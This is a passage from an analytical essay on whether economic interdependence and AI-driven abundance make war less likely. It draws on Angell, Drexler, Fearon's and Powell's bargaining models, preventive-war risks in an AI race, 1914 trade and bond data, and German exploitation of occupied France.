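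Hassabis expects the things people fight over to become so plentiful that there is no reason to fight for them, so this argument doesn't depend on the odds of winning. It could well apply to a dispute over a river, if both countries had coasts and could build desalination plants. It applies less well to things that energy cannot produce. When Perrigo objected that land is finite and that people could still amass wealth from asteroids, Hassabis accepted that many things are finite today. He said people would probably still want power, which would have to be "addressed politically", and that abundance would probably call for a new political philosophy.

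In the same interview, Hassabis defended Google's decision to drop its pledge to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use, partly on the grounds that the world had become much more dangerous. He also said that the infrastructure for mining space would take decades to build. He can consistently expect a dangerous period followed by a peaceful one, but his hopes for abundance are then no reassurance about the years in between. He was still forecasting radical abundance in February 2026, when he told Fortune that a "new golden era of discovery" would arrive within 10 or 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). That forecast was about medicine, energy and space travel, and the link to conflict comes from the earlier interview.

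MacAskill and Moorhouse also write that rising incomes seem to make war less likely and to lead societies to invest more in safety, citing Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* for the claim about war. They argue that richer people care more about avoiding catastrophic losses and will pay more to extend their lives. By this reasoning, societies would handle AI more cautiously if it made them much richer before it became very dangerous.

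The order of events matters a great deal because the same authors expect rapid technological progress to increase the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. One reason is that new weapons and sudden shifts in power could make war more tempting. The authors also warn that a few people or countries might capture most of the gains. They write that abundance "could strongly encourage cooperation", and they list it as an opportunity that people would have to secure.

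### Angell and Drexler compared

Angell and Drexler disagree about what a victor wins. Angell thought that seizing modern wealth would destroy it. Drexler assumes that a victor can seize wealth intact, but argues that it would be worth little to someone who could be rich without it. If robots did the work and a conqueror could simply take them over, Angell's argument would fail, but Drexler's might still hold. Drexler's would fail if AI made countries only moderately richer, though Angell's might not.

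Angell and Drexler also use different evidence. Angell cited bond prices, the finances of Alsace-Lorraine and the French indemnity, which his critics could check. Drexler has a model and a judgment about what people would want in circumstances no one has experienced, so his argument is harder to refute and there is less reason to rely on it.

Angell and Drexler both thought leaders' beliefs mattered a great deal, and both wanted to change them before a crisis. Neither predicted that war would end, but both sometimes used stronger language than their arguments support. In the talk, Drexler said that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd once everyone knew that, in a future of great abundance, "fighting over something is worthless". His model supports, at most, the claim that fighting over the gas and fish there would not be worth the risk, and governments also care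 about who controls those waters.

| | Angell | Drexler |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Seizing modern wealth destroys the credit and cooperation that produce it, so victory does not enrich the victor | An equal share of a vastly larger total is worth so much that a bigger share does not justify the risk |
| Assumptions | Rivals have advanced commercial economies with little seizable wealth | Leaders foresee the expansion and face one decision about it; a failed grab forfeits it, or people stop wanting much more; defenses are stable |
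| Strength of prediction | War is futile, but remains likely until beliefs change | Incentives to fight over resources weaken if the conditions hold; other causes of war remain |

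## Formal models of why states fight wars that destroy wealth

Angell and Drexler both tried to show that victory would not be worth the losses from a war. Fearon asked why governments that know about these losses still fight. War would be wasteful in every crisis, including those that lead to war, so waste alone cannot explain why other crises end peacefully.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and taking everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 minus 10, or 50, from a war, so it should accept any settlement that gives it more than 50. B can expect 40 minus 10, or 30, so it should accept any settlement that gives A less than 70. Both sides are therefore better off with any division that gives A between 50 and 70 than with a war. These divisions form the bargaining range, and its width of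 20 equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

Fearon proved that a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war exists whenever war is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for all or nothing. His result undercuts the common view that war is rational when its expected benefits exceed its costs. A state that expects a net gain of 50 from fighting has no reason to fight if its rival offers 55.

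Greater wealth doesn't necessarily widen the bargaining range. If the prize and the costs both grow a thousandfold, the range still runs from 50 to 70 percent of the prize. If the prize grows to 100,000 and each side's costs stay at 10, the range narrows to between 59.99 and 60.01 percent.

### Private information

Governments can fail to settle within the bargaining range if they disagree about who would win. If A puts its chances at 60 percent and B puts its own at 70 percent, A will insist on at least 50 and B on at least 60, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Rational leaders should suspect that the other side knows something they don't, and both could gain by sharing what they know. Fearon argued that they often cannot, because each side gets better terms by exaggerating its strength and may fight better by concealing it.

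His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, expected Russia to win easily, and they refused repeated Japanese offers of compromise. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how good its largely untested army was. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

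War can also happen when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight. A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that war would cost B 30 and a 40 percent chance that it would cost B 10. B will accept a demand for 70 in either case. It will accept a demand for 90 if war would cost it 30, but will fight if war would cost it 10, leaving A with 50 on average. Demanding 90 is therefore worth 74 to A on average, compared with 70 for the smaller demand, so A demands 90 and runs a 40 percent risk of war. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, since it would say so whether or not it was true. Mobilizing troops or making a public commitment is more convincing because it is costly, but it can also make war more likely.

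The size of the prize doesn't affect A's choice here. With a prize of 1,000 and the same costs, the larger demand is still worth 4 more than the safe one, and if the costs also grow tenfold, it is worth 40 more. A higher cost of war can change A's choice, and A would make the safe demand if both sides knew that a war would also cost each of them more than 5 in lost trade.

That supports commercial peace, but the result depends on how the crisis unfolds. Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, treated crises as contests of resolve and found that, in theory, trade could make war more or less likely. Trade makes A less willing to start a crisis, but it also makes B less willing to resist, which gives A more reason to start one. Suppose A would gain 10 if B gave way and lose 12 in a war. If B would resist half the time, A could expect to lose 1 from a challenge, so it holds back.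 Now suppose trade raises A's loss from war to 16 and cuts the chance that B resists to 30 percent. A can then expect to gain 2.2 from a challenge, so the risk of war rises from zero to 30 percent. If the chance of resistance had fallen only to 45 percent, A would still have held back.

Trade can also help governments communicate. A government can show resolve without sending troops by breaking off valuable commerce, a loss that a bluffer would rather avoid. Even when communication fails, war may not follow, since the demand for 90 succeeds 60 percent of the time. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke compared explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin landed heads.

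### Indivisible stakes

Bargaining could also fail because nobody can divide the prize, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon accepted this in principle but thought it rare, because states can usually pay compensation or link one dispute to another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President William McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Nationalism has since made such sales harder, which Fearon attributed to domestic politics rather than to land being indivisible.

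Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate cause of war. A and B could draw lots for the prize, with A having a 60 percent chance of winning. The draw would be worth an average of 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 from fighting. But they can't rely on a draw because the loser might go to war anyway, so the difficulty is getting both sides to keep the agreement.

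### Shifting power

Powell thought explanations based on private information left out an important kind of war. These explanations usually imply that a government would rather make concessions than fight once it knew what its rival wanted. But Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain about Hitler's aims, and civil wars often continue for years after each side has learned the other's strength. Powell therefore looked for causes of war that would remain even if neither side had secrets.

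The most important cause is a large, rapid shift in power. A declining state may attack a rising one even if it never expects the rising state to attack. As Fearon put it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. The rising state would promise moderation to avoid an attack while it is weak, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. German leaders' fear of decline before 1914 is a much-debated example.

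A two-period version of Powell's model shows how large the shift must be. Output is 1 in each period, and the winner of a war in the first period controls all of it in both. A's chance of winning is p1 now and will fall to p2, and war destroys a fraction d of output. Attacking now is therefore worth 2 × p1 × (1 − d) to A. If A waits, B can concede at most the whole of today's output, worth 1. In the second period B will leave A only what A could get by fighting then, which is p2 × (1 − d). A attacks if

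2 × p1 × (1 − d) > 1 + p2 × (1 − d).

Suppose A's chance of winning will fall from 80 to 20 percent. If war destroys a tenth of output, attacking is worth 1.44 to A, while waiting is worth 1.18 even if B offers everything it has today, so A attacks. If war destroys 30 percent, attacking is worth 1.12 and waiting 1.14, so A waits. The threshold is about 29 percent. Here, as in Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms. Powell lets the declining state make the offers, which makes peace worth more to it and lowers the threshold to about 17 percent.

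Multiplying output in both periods by a thousand multiplies every term by a thousand, so the factor cancels. The result depends on the fraction of output that war destroys, not the amount. A world a thousand times richer is therefore no safer in this model if its wars destroy the same share of its wealth.

First-strike advantages work in a similar way, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first. Suppose two equal states each have a 60 percent chance of winning if they strike first, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. Each can expect 54 percent of the original prize from a surprise attack, so no peaceful division can give both states as much as they expect from attacking. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages cause wars by themselves, but thought they made other disputes harder to settle.

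Power can also shift within a country. Powell described a ruling faction that fights because victory would help it stay in office. Suppose a country has a 70 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the stake. It should accept any settlement worth more than 63 percent of the stake, and its enemy should concede up to 73 percent. But suppose the ruling faction takes 80 percent of the country's share while in office and 20 percent when out of office. If it has an even chance of surviving a settlement and a 90 percent chance of surviving a victory, it will prefer war to any settlement worth less than 93 percent, which is more than the enemy would concede. The result again depends on these proportions, not on the size of the stake.

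### Growth and diminishing marginal utility

Total output cancels out only if it grows equally before and after the shift in power. AI-driven growth might come mostly after the shift, in which case its effect depends on what a war would do to that growth. The table is based on the same fall in A's chances and a war that destroys 30 percent of output.

| Output in the second period | Effect of a war now on growth | Value to A of attacking | Value to A of waiting |
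|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No growth to affect | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | Growth continues | 561 | 141 |
| 1,000 | Growth never happens | 1.12 | 141 |

If the expansion would continue after a war, the prospect of abundance makes A much more likely to attack. B can offer A only today's output, which is tiny compared with the share of future wealth A will lose as it weakens. If a war now would prevent the expansion, A has an overwhelming reason to wait. This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that leaders who expect abundance would want to protect it. But if a later war would also destroy the expansion, A could threaten very little by then. B would leave A only 0.14, and A would again be choosing between payoffs of 1.12 and 1.14.

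These calculations treat every unit of wealth as equally valuable. If wealth has diminishing marginal utility, abundance could still discourage war, because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. When victory would bring little that either side wants, even a few hundred deaths are a large cost by comparison, and the bargaining range widens.

How much A would gain from victory depends partly on how the stronger side, B, would behave in peacetime. Under the satisfaction score x ÷ (x + 0.5), people who have plenty want hardly anything more. If the total is 1,000, a tenth of it gives A a score of 0.995, so A would gain almost nothing by fighting if B would leave it that much. But if A would have only a 20 percent chance of winning after the shift, B could push A down to about an eighth of one unit, a score of 0.2, before A preferred to fight. A would then have as much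 to fear from decline as it would in a poor world.

But B would have little reason to push so hard, since taking nearly all of the 1,000 units instead of half would raise its score by only 0.0005. This seems to be the best way to fit the abundance argument into the bargaining model. Abundance would make a strong state's promises easier to believe because the state would gain less by breaking them.

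Logarithmic utility would not have this effect, because only ratios would matter, as in the gamble on 90 percent of the total. The argument also fails if B wants power over A for its own sake. A state that has nearly all the wealth it wants is also harder to buy off. If A's score is 0.999, no payment could add more than 0.001, so A would not give up a holy site worth 0.01 to it for any amount of money.

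### Spending on arms

Abundance might not reduce military spending either. In a standard contest model, often named after Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning a prize R equals its share of total arms spending. If A spends a and B spends b, one more unit of spending by A raises its expected winnings by R × b ÷ (a + b)². A keeps spending until that gain falls to one unit. When the two sides are alike, each spends R ÷ 4, so military spending rises in proportion to the prize.

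Two competing states therefore spend half the value of the prize on arms between them, whatever its size. They spend 25 each when the prize is 100, and 25,000 each when it is 100,000. Diminishing marginal utility need not lower this share, because it reduces the value of the money spent on weapons as well as the value of the prize.

Arms spending can become a reason for war, because a war that removed a threat might cost less than deterring it forever. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. Eisenhower wrote that the United States would then have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best available moment. The United States never started such a war, but the letter shows that a president considered the idea.

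### Preventive war over AI

The power-shift model matters for AI because some people expect the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, to dominate all the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what would follow if this expectation were true, without arguing that it is. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear forces, a government that expected a rival to build it would face the kind of sudden decline that makes preventive war rational. That government would have a reason to attack data centers and chip factories before the project was complete.

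Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack a nuclear power despite the risk of nuclear retaliation. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and bet that its victim would also want to avoid a nuclear war. In the model, a limited strike lowers the fraction that war destroys. They think a state could race without a serious risk of such an attack only if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake or thought they could win the race themselves. They consider secrecy unlikely at the scale required.

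A close race could therefore discourage attack, but it can also make both states more afraid to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game model of two states choosing whether to race or pause. In the model, fear of a rival's first-mover advantage is strongest when the two are nearly level, so both may race even if they think the result could be ruinous. A pause is easier to sustain when losing control of AI would do great harm, or when the winner's advantage is smaller.

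There are good reasons to doubt that a preventive attack would happen. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that their intelligence would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike.

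The feared loss of power may also never happen. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argued that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, A's chance of winning would not fall far enough to justify an attack.

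Rendall and colleagues, however, note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also expect an AI race to make a war over Taiwan more likely. The practical objections are weaker in Taiwan's case, because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from one island instead of hundreds of scattered sites. A government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail would have the same reason to act.

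The practical objections are probably the strongest, since they apply even to leaders who take superintelligence seriously. Disbelief offers much less protection because it could disappear quickly. President Donald Trump already says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although a slogan about competition does not show a belief in superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, expects China to follow American progress closely, but notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

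*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that would raise or lower the risk of such an attack. It considers wars to seize AGI's advantages as well as wars to deny them to a rival. In the newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), Clark concluded from their research that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. He saw a dilemma for anyone advising governments, because telling leaders what AI might do could also give them a reason to attack.

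Drexler's argument has the same difficulty because it depends on leaders foreseeing abundance. A leader convinced that AI will multiply wealth a thousandfold will probably also expect it to transform military power. For a state that thinks it is losing the race, the prospect of abundance is reassuring only if war would put that abundance at risk and the state can trust the race's winner to share it.

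## The outbreak of war in 1914 as a test

Europe's great powers went to war in 1914 after their economies had grown steadily more connected for four decades. Ferguson (2008) writes in *Earning from History?* that international flows of goods, capital and labor were larger relative to world output than they would be again until the 1990s. Critics of commercial peace have long treated the war as the theory's clearest failure, and some of its defenders agree. Other defenders reply that the war started where there was the least trade, or that governments had never practiced the free trade the theory requires.

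### Trade and investment before the war

World trade almost doubled between 1870 and 1900, then grew by nearly half before the war. By then exports and imports together equaled 54 percent of national output in France, 52 percent in Britain and 38 percent in Germany, but only 16 percent in Austria-Hungary. Britain invested 4 to 5 percent of its output abroad in an average year. By 1914 the London Stock Exchange was trading a third of the world's securities, according to *Saving the City*, as reported in the London Review of Books. German investors financed iron mines in the French district of Longwy-Briey, although France still wanted Alsace-Lorraine back.

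Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, worked out how much of each country's trade went to each partner in 1913.

| Pair | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 14% | 45% |
| Britain and Germany | 10% | 12% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9% | 37% |
| France and Germany | 12% | 7% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4% | 3% |

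Engelsberg Ideas' *The end of Pax Britannica* describes Britain and Germany as each other's largest trading partner, but according to these figures, Germany traded more with Russia than with Britain.

Germany did almost a third of its trade with Russia, France and Britain, the three powers it was fighting by August 4, 1914. That trade equaled about 12 percent of German output, and half of it or slightly more was imports. Thoenig's rule of thumb, which he fitted to modern economies, implies that losing this trade would reduce German consumption by roughly 3 percent. The estimate leaves out the overseas trade that the British navy could stop, but it suggests that even Europe's busiest trading partners stood to lose less from broken trade than from the fighting itself. Austria-Hungary's trade with Russia equaled less than 1 percent of its output, so it had almost no such trade to lose.

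### What investors expected

A government bond pays fixed interest, so its yield rises when its price falls. If investors had expected a war, they would have sold the bonds of the countries likely to fight, and yields would have gone up. Ferguson collected the weekly figures from *The Economist*. Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated on June 28, and Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia on July 23.

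| Bond yield, percent a year | June 26 | July 17 | July 24 | July 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |
| France | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Austria | 4.71 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |

The day after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, British bond yields were the same as before the assassination, and only Austrian yields had risen much. In an earlier version of his research on bond markets, Ferguson (2005) quoted Bloch's estimate that a war would immediately lower the price of securities by 25 to 50 percent. If investors accepted the lower figure, each 1 percent fall in a bond's price would reflect a rise of 4 percentage points in the perceived chance of war. British bonds did not fall in the first four weeks after the assassination, so investors apparently saw no added risk. In the last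 week of the crisis they fell by about 6 percent, which would imply a chance of roughly one in four, although some of the selling came from people who needed cash.

Investors knew that a war would be ruinous. In 1885, *The Economist* had described the financial damage it would likely cause, and on July 22, 1914, a Russian diplomat in Berlin warned a German counterpart that German investors would pay for Austria's policy with their own securities. But investors misjudged how likely war was. Roberts, in *The unknown financial crisis of 1914*, notes that governments had defused the diplomatic crises of the three previous summers. Investors had also become less sensitive to politics. Ferguson (2006), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880.

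Ferguson attributes investors' calm partly to plentiful credit, which gave them a false sense of security. Some of the calm may have been justified, since *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* finds that better economic fundamentals account for part of the fall in borrowing costs for poorer countries. Ferguson also argues that most traditional explanations of the war must be badly flawed, because such well-informed people did not see it coming. That seems to expect too much of bondholders, since a small number of officials made the key decisions of July 1914 in secret, including Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary.

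The panic spread much as Angell had imagined. Foreign debtors stopped sending money to London, banks called in their loans, and brokers who had borrowed to buy shares went bankrupt. Vienna's stock exchange closed on July 27, the other continental exchanges had closed by July 30, and London and New York followed the next day, all before any great power had declared war on another. London's exchange stayed shut until January.

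But governments contained the damage. Britain postponed most debt payments, printed emergency banknotes and promised to cover the Bank of England's losses on unpaid bills. By the end of the year British and Russian bonds had fallen about 9 percent, French bonds 13 percent and Austrian bonds 23 percent, all less than Bloch's lower estimate. The financial pressure Angell had counted on came too late to influence the decision for war, and governments then suspended the rules that would have intensified the pressure.

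### Where the war began

The simplest reading is that interdependence failed, since trade reached a peak and the largest war Europe had yet seen followed. Gartzke and Lupu object that this treats Europe as a single economy. They distinguish a closely connected western group from an eastern group made up of Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire, the Balkan states and Russia. Russia also belonged to the western group through its trade with Germany. The average trading tie made up about 10 percent of a country's trade in the western group, compared with 5 percent in the east.

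Between 1871 and 1913 the western powers had many crises but did not go to war with one another. In 1893 Britain pressed Siam, its client, to give up territory that France wanted. In 1898 France withdrew its troops after a standoff with Britain at Fashoda in Africa. In 1904 the Russian navy fired on British fishing boats that it had mistaken for Japanese warships, and Britain did not retaliate, even though it was allied with Japan. During the same period, disputes in the eastern group led to six wars.

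The best evidence that economic ties helped keep the peace comes from 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco to challenge French control. French lenders withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, share prices fell, and German financiers demanded that their government reduce the tension. Germany backed down. This is the kind of pressure Angell had in mind, but it was only one reason for the retreat. Germany's navy was too weak to take on France and Britain together, and its ally Austria-Hungary had no important interest in Morocco.

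The July 1914 crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which by then probably traded very little. In 1906 Austria-Hungary had refused to import Serbian livestock, and Serbia had found other customers. The embargo removed one of the few economic reasons the two countries had to avoid war.

Gartzke and Lupu explain why Germany and Russia joined in by comparing the Balkan crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other, the one who swerves is humiliated, and both crash if neither does. Russia backed down in 1909, after Germany threatened war over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. In 1912 Germany backed down by refusing to support Austria-Hungary, and Russia then did the same with Serbia. Germany and Russia each tried to make their next threat more convincing by tying themselves more closely to their allies. This gave Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had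 less trade to lose, more influence over whether the whole continent would fight.

Each power also expected the other to back down again, partly because a war would do the other so much harm. This is possible in Morrow's model, where trade can encourage a challenge by making the other side seem less likely to resist.

The weak point in this account is the trade between Germany and Russia. They traded more than any other pair in the table, yet a local war became a European one when Russia mobilized and Germany declared war on it. Mulligan and Levy (2019), in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, add that the contrast between east and west is overstated, because the Balkan states also took part in international capital markets. The stakes also differed, because Britain and France could settle a colonial dispute with land that belonged to neither, as they did in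 Siam, whereas Austria-Hungary saw Serbian nationalism as a threat to its survival.

Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they have a correlation, not a detailed record of leaders holding back for the sake of trade. They point out that such a record may not exist, since leaders who avoid a fight for economic reasons may credit diplomacy instead. Their evidence still shows that 1914 is a poor test of the theory if one looks only at Europe's total trade.

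They find a similar pattern after the war began. Bulgaria, Romania, Portugal and the Ottoman Empire chose to join, while Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which depended much more on trade, stayed neutral. Belgium also depended heavily on trade, and Angell had pointed to investors' trust in it, but Germany invaded it in the first days of the war.

### Tariffs, recruits and fear of Russia

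Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney argued in 2007 that most theorists of commercial peace focus on the amount of trade when they should focus on trade barriers. Before 1914, steamships and railroads made transport so much cheaper that trade grew even as governments raised tariffs. An essay published by the IMF (2025) names the United States, Germany, France, Russia and Japan as the empires building these tariff walls. McDonald and Sweeney reasoned that exporters who can compete abroad without state help have a strong interest in peace, while industries that rely on protection have less to lose from an aggressive foreign policy. Using data on 32 states from 1865 to 1914, they found that states with lower barriers took part in fewer militarized disputes.

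This could explain why Germany and Russia were hostile despite trading heavily, since tariff rates between them were rising before the war. But a government that expects war may also raise tariffs to become more self-sufficient. McDonald and Sweeney tried to allow for this statistically and still found the effect, though they conceded that their method might not have fully solved the problem. Gartzke and Lupu prefer to measure trade itself because they think protection was closely connected to the forces that drove states to war. Mulligan and Levy also cite research by the historian Cornelius Torp, who found that Germany's well-known coalition of landowners and heavy industry had only limited influence on tariffs and foreign policy.

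In *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe*, David Rowe (1999) blamed trade itself. He started from the standard economic result that trade raises the earnings of whatever a country has in abundance compared with the rest of the world. All five of Europe's great powers had abundant labor, so trade raised the wages men could earn outside the army at a time when land warfare still depended mainly on the number of soldiers.

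Britain doubled the net pay of recruits in the late nineteenth century but still could not find enough. From 1910 to 1913 it needed 34,000 new soldiers a year and attracted about 28,600. It lowered the minimum height for recruits from 5 feet 8 inches in 1861 to 5 feet 3 inches by 1914.

Rowe argued that obstacles to raising armies, which writers on commercial peace usually welcome, could also make war more likely. In his account, each government struggled to find soldiers, feared that it was falling behind its rivals, and so had a reason to fight before its position became untenable. In a 2005 article he added that such states are worse at deterring attack and rely more on their allies.

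Rowe claimed only that his evidence showed the theory was plausible. British recruiting figures are also a weak guide to the other powers, because only Britain relied on volunteers. Germany and France, which used conscription, both passed laws in 1913 to enlarge their armies.

Other historians emphasize Germany's fear of Russia. Russia was expanding its army under a program due to finish in 1917, and French loans were helping it build railroads that would bring its troops to the front faster. Some German generals believed they could win a war in 1914 but not a few years later, which would make the war a case of the commitment problem. Gartzke and Lupu doubt this explanation because Germany was a rising power, but Germany could have been gaining on Britain and France while expecting to fall behind Russia.

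German opinion was also divided. Mulligan and Levy dispute Dale Copeland's view that German aggression stemmed from pessimism about future trade. They point out that many political and business leaders expected continued peace and trade to strengthen Germany's position. If they are right, trade gave Germany a good reason to wait, but Russia's growing strength, partly financed by foreign investors, gave it a reason to fight soon.

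Mulligan and Levy argue that interdependence both helped keep the peace and made a general war more likely after 1911. The great powers competed for influence over smaller states through loans, trade deals and teams of advisers. Austria-Hungary and Russia did badly and turned to military force to compensate. Austria-Hungary's 1906 embargo on Serbian livestock fits this account well. Serbia escaped its economic dependence on Austria-Hungary, which annexed Bosnia in 1908. This account is probably the most persuasive because it can explain why economic pressure helped restrain Germany in 1911 but did little to restrain Austria-Hungary in 1914.

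### What the victors gained

The outcome supports Angell's claim that even the winners of a great war would lose by it. More than 10 million people died. By 1920, British investors who had held on to government bonds had lost 46 percent after inflation, and those who had held on to British shares had lost 27 percent. Russia entered the war on what became the winning side, but its empire collapsed, and the Bolshevik government stopped paying Russia's foreign debts in 1918.

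The victors gained territory and reparations. France recovered Alsace-Lorraine, the Allies divided up Germany's colonies, and Britain and France took control of much of the Ottoman Middle East. In 1921 the Allies set Germany's reparations at 132 billion gold marks, but they had received only about 20 billion by the time payments ended in 1932. That was about £1 billion at the prewar exchange rate for all the victors together, while Britain's national debt alone had risen by more than £6 billion during the war. This fits Jones's version of the argument better than Angell's, since the victors profited from their conquests, but by far less than the war had cost them.

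The United States came out of the war in much better shape. A British investor who had moved everything into leading American shares just before the war would have been about 47 percent better off by 1923. The country had spent most of the war selling and lending to the Allies from a safe distance, so its success is not evidence that conquest is profitable.

Serbia is a harder case for an economic theory of war. It lost a larger share of its people than almost any other country, yet it ended the war at the center of a new South Slav kingdom that included Bosnia. This was Serbian nationalists' main goal, and any calculation of lost trade would have left out its value to them.

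### What one war can show

Before the war, the British socialist writer Henry Noel Brailsford predicted that there would be "no more wars among the six great powers." The war proved him wrong, along with anyone else who thought trade had made such wars impossible, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that trade makes war less likely.

Suppose the yearly chance of a war between European great powers would be 2 percent if trade had no effect and 1 percent if trade halved the risk. No such war occurred from 1872 to 1913, and one broke out in 1914. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should now put the probability that trade halves the risk at about 43 percent. The outbreak is evidence against the claim that trade reduces the risk, but the 42 years of peace before it offset most of that evidence. Those years could also have been peaceful for other reasons,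 so estimating trade's actual effect requires many more cases.

This calculation counts 1914 as a single war, regardless of its size. Gartzke and Lupu think it would be misleading to dismiss a war on that scale as an outlier. If, as they argue, alliances can draw closely connected powers into a fight between states that trade very little, trade could make wars rarer without making them smaller.

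## Conquest, embargo and energy trade since 1918

Between 1940 and 1944, Nazi Germany occupied several of the world's most developed economies and tried to take as much from them as it could. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman used these occupations to argue that, contrary to Angell's thesis, conquering an industrial society can be profitable if the conqueror is ruthless enough.

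### What Germany took from Western Europe

Liberman studied five occupations of industrial societies and found that harsh repression usually kept resistance low. Many scholars had assumed that nationalism would make any modern country very hard to occupy, because people would strike and commit sabotage. Liberman also thought modern societies were easier to coerce, because people who no longer farm must work for wages or starve.

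France made the largest payments to Germany. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares them with French output. The figures leave out goods that Germany seized without compensation, and France was occupied for only part of the first and last years, 1940 and 1944.

| Year | Payments to Germany, percent of French output |
|---|---|
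| 1940 | 19.5 |
| 1941 | 36.8 |
| 1942 | 36.9 |
| 1943 | 55.5 |
| 1944 | 27.9 |

France paid a total of 111 percent of one year's prewar output. The indemnity of 1871, which Angell thought had done Germany no good, came to 25 percent of a year's output.

Germany avoided the collapse of credit that Angell had predicted by letting most French owners keep their property. It charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. The Bank of France credited the money to a German account, and German buyers spent it on French goods. Manufacturers got paid, while taxpayers, savers and anyone holding cash bore the loss. A French finance official later said that the Germans paid "with the money that they stole from us". Germany took more than a third of French output in 1941 while mostly respecting private property, although Angell had assumed that a victor who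 respected it would gain nothing.

Klemann writes in *The Economics of the Second World War* that occupied Europe covered 28.6 percent of the cost of Germany's war. He considers this a failure, because the occupied economies were together about twice the size of Germany's. His figures imply that the western countries contributed roughly 30 percent as much to the war as Germany did, relative to the size of their economies and excluding loot and forced labor. Liberman gave a higher estimate, and thought it conservative to value a conquered country at half as much as a committed ally. Part of the gap is probably because Germany held these countries for only about four years.

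Klemann attributes France's shortfall to a lack of coal and raw materials, which Germany would not spare, rather than to sabotage. The forced recruitment of workers did provoke resistance. For each man taken from Western Europe, two went into hiding, so the local economies lost much more than Germany gained.

Occupied Western Europe contributed about 1,170 Reichsmarks per person to Germany, and occupied Eastern Europe about 90. Western output per head was only about twice as high, so poverty explains little of the gap. This fits Liberman's view that developed economies are the most profitable to conquer. But the German army was also fighting, plundering and destroying across Eastern Europe, and Nazi racism made German rule there far more murderous.

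Germany could also get goods without conquest. Sweden sold it iron ore and ball bearings. Switzerland sold it machinery and let it run up unpaid bills worth nearly 10.7 percent of Swiss output by 1945. Golson argues in the same volume that such concessions helped keep the neutrals independent.

Liberman left out the cost of winning the territory and of other countries' reactions, and accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once those are included. His evidence therefore refutes Angell's claim that the victor gets nothing, but is compatible with Jones's claim that the gains are smaller than the cost of the war. Jones's argument cannot rule out conquests that cost little, such as Germany's six-week defeat of France. Germany later lost everything it had gained because it was also at war with Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States.

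### Whether conquest still pays

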